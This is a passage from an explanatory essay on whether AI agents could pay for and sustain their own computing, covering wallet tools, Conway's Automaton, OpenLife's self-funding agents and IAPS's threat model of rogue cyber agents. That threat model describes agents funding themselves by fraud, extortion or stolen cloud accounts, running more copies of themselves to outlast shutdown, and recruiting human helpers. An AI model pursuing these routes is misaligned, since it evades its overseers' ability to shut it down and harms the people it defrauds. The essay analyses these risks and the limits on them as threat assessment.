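Alby described the project as an experiment, so the agent didn't start on its own. In its announcement, the company didn't say who supplied the bitcoin, but it was presumably the person running the experiment. *Bitcoin payments in OpenClaw*, Alby's instructions for a popular agent program, has a human owner start the wallet service and connect the agent to it. The wallet software can also limit what a connected program spends each month. Alby benefits from publicity about agents that use bitcoin, but its claim is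 modest, since the models in RepliBench could already handle cryptocurrency and order a machine.

Conway has built a service for AI agents that rent their own servers. Its open-source software, Automaton, creates a wallet when it starts and can rent virtual machines from Conway's cloud. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, the program monitors its balance and spends less when money runs low. If it doesn't earn enough to keep running, it stops. Its written rules require it to accept this rather than spam or defraud anyone, and they give its creator full rights to inspect what it does. Someone who copied the software could presumably rewrite those rules. As supplied, though, an automaton depends on Conway alone for its servers, so the company could cut it off by closing its account.

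Agents have found it harder to earn money than to spend it. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a long-running experiment with agents that are supposed to support themselves. After about 79 days, an agent called sami compiled 20 of its essays into a short book and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside a task set by the researchers, who were still covering the running costs.

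A much richer agent, Terminal of Truths, owed its fortune to publicity. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), it received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and promoted the coin until the holding was worth more than $1 million. On paper, that would pay for a lot of servers. But people had given the agent its wallet and coins, and the coins were valuable partly because an AI promoting them was a novelty. Later agents probably can't count on the same attention.

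### Could an agent keep itself running?

IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) discusses future AI agents that could carry out complex cyberattacks for weeks or months without continuous human supervision. It argues that such agents might support themselves even if their operators lost control of them. IAPS estimates that they might be feasible between 2028 and 2030, but calls this a naive extrapolation of recent progress.

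The argument is that an agent needs computing to do anything, and could buy it with cryptocurrency, without a bank, or steal it from other people's cloud accounts. It could get money from paid work, trading, donations, fraud or extortion. If it earned more than it spent, it could pay to run more copies of itself, and the authorities would then have to find all of them. IAPS considers this more speculative than the danger of criminals and governments using such agents as tools. It also thinks early versions might run out of money before they did much damage.

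*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out the financial condition. Over any period, the agent's expected revenue R must at least equal its costs:

E[R] ≥ C<sub>inference</sub> + C<sub>tools</sub> + C<sub>cloud</sub> + C<sub>transactions</sub> + C<sub>retries</sub>

These are the costs of running the model, using outside services, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. An agent that succeeds at a job one time in five pays for about five attempts for each fee it earns.

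The income in *OpenLife* was far too low to cover server rent. At the prices in the previous section, renting one gaming card to run a small model costs $259 a month, so sami's $5 would have paid for about 14 hours, or less than ten minutes on the eight H200s that a trillion-parameter model needs. An agent could avoid renting GPUs by using a commercial model over the internet, but the company that runs the model could then close the agent's account.

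More capable agents will earn more, but so will their competitors. If an agent can make $1,000 a month from honest work that costs it $300, people can run the same kind of agent to do that work and keep the $700. They can also open bank accounts, sign contracts and reassure customers. As more people do this, the price of the work should fall towards the cost of doing it, which would leave an independent agent with little money for emergencies or for running new copies of itself.

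Crime could pay better, since income from theft doesn't depend on what competitors charge. But victims complain to hosts and go to the police. IAPS regards money laundering as the main constraint on criminal income. Investigators could also trace the agent's payments on the public ledger, and a company could freeze any money that passed through an exchange.

An agent is also more exposed to a takedown than a human criminal. MaxiDed's customers treated their servers as disposable because they could order new ones. If a host closes the server that holds an agent's only copy, the agent can't order a replacement. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that any agent that depends on one host or one verified account can stop working however much money it has. Extra copies would reduce the risk, but each one adds to the bill and can attract its own complaints.

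An AI agent would have one advantage over human cybercriminals, because police can't arrest it. They could threaten its operator or helpers with prison, but if it had neither, they would have to rely on taking away its servers and money. IAPS thinks continuous pressure like this might keep the number of such agents low, much as it limits ordinary cybercrime. For the number to grow, each copy would have to pay for more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shut it down.

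Most of these agents would probably also need human helpers. IAPS expects them to need people for verified accounts, company registrations and anything involving physical equipment. It cites North Korean workers who used AI to get and do remote jobs at American companies but still relied on people in the United States to receive and run their laptops. An agent could offer to pay helpers, but it could hardly take them to court if they kept the money without doing the work, and any of them could report it. Stealing access to someone else's cloud account would avoid much of this, and IAPS thinks a hacking agent may find it more attractive than renting, though the account's owner may notice the bill within days.

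An agent with a willing human partner would have far fewer problems. The partner could pay the first deposit, pass the identity check and replace a lost server, while the agent did most of the work. A host that asked for identification would have the same problem with this partner as with an account mule.
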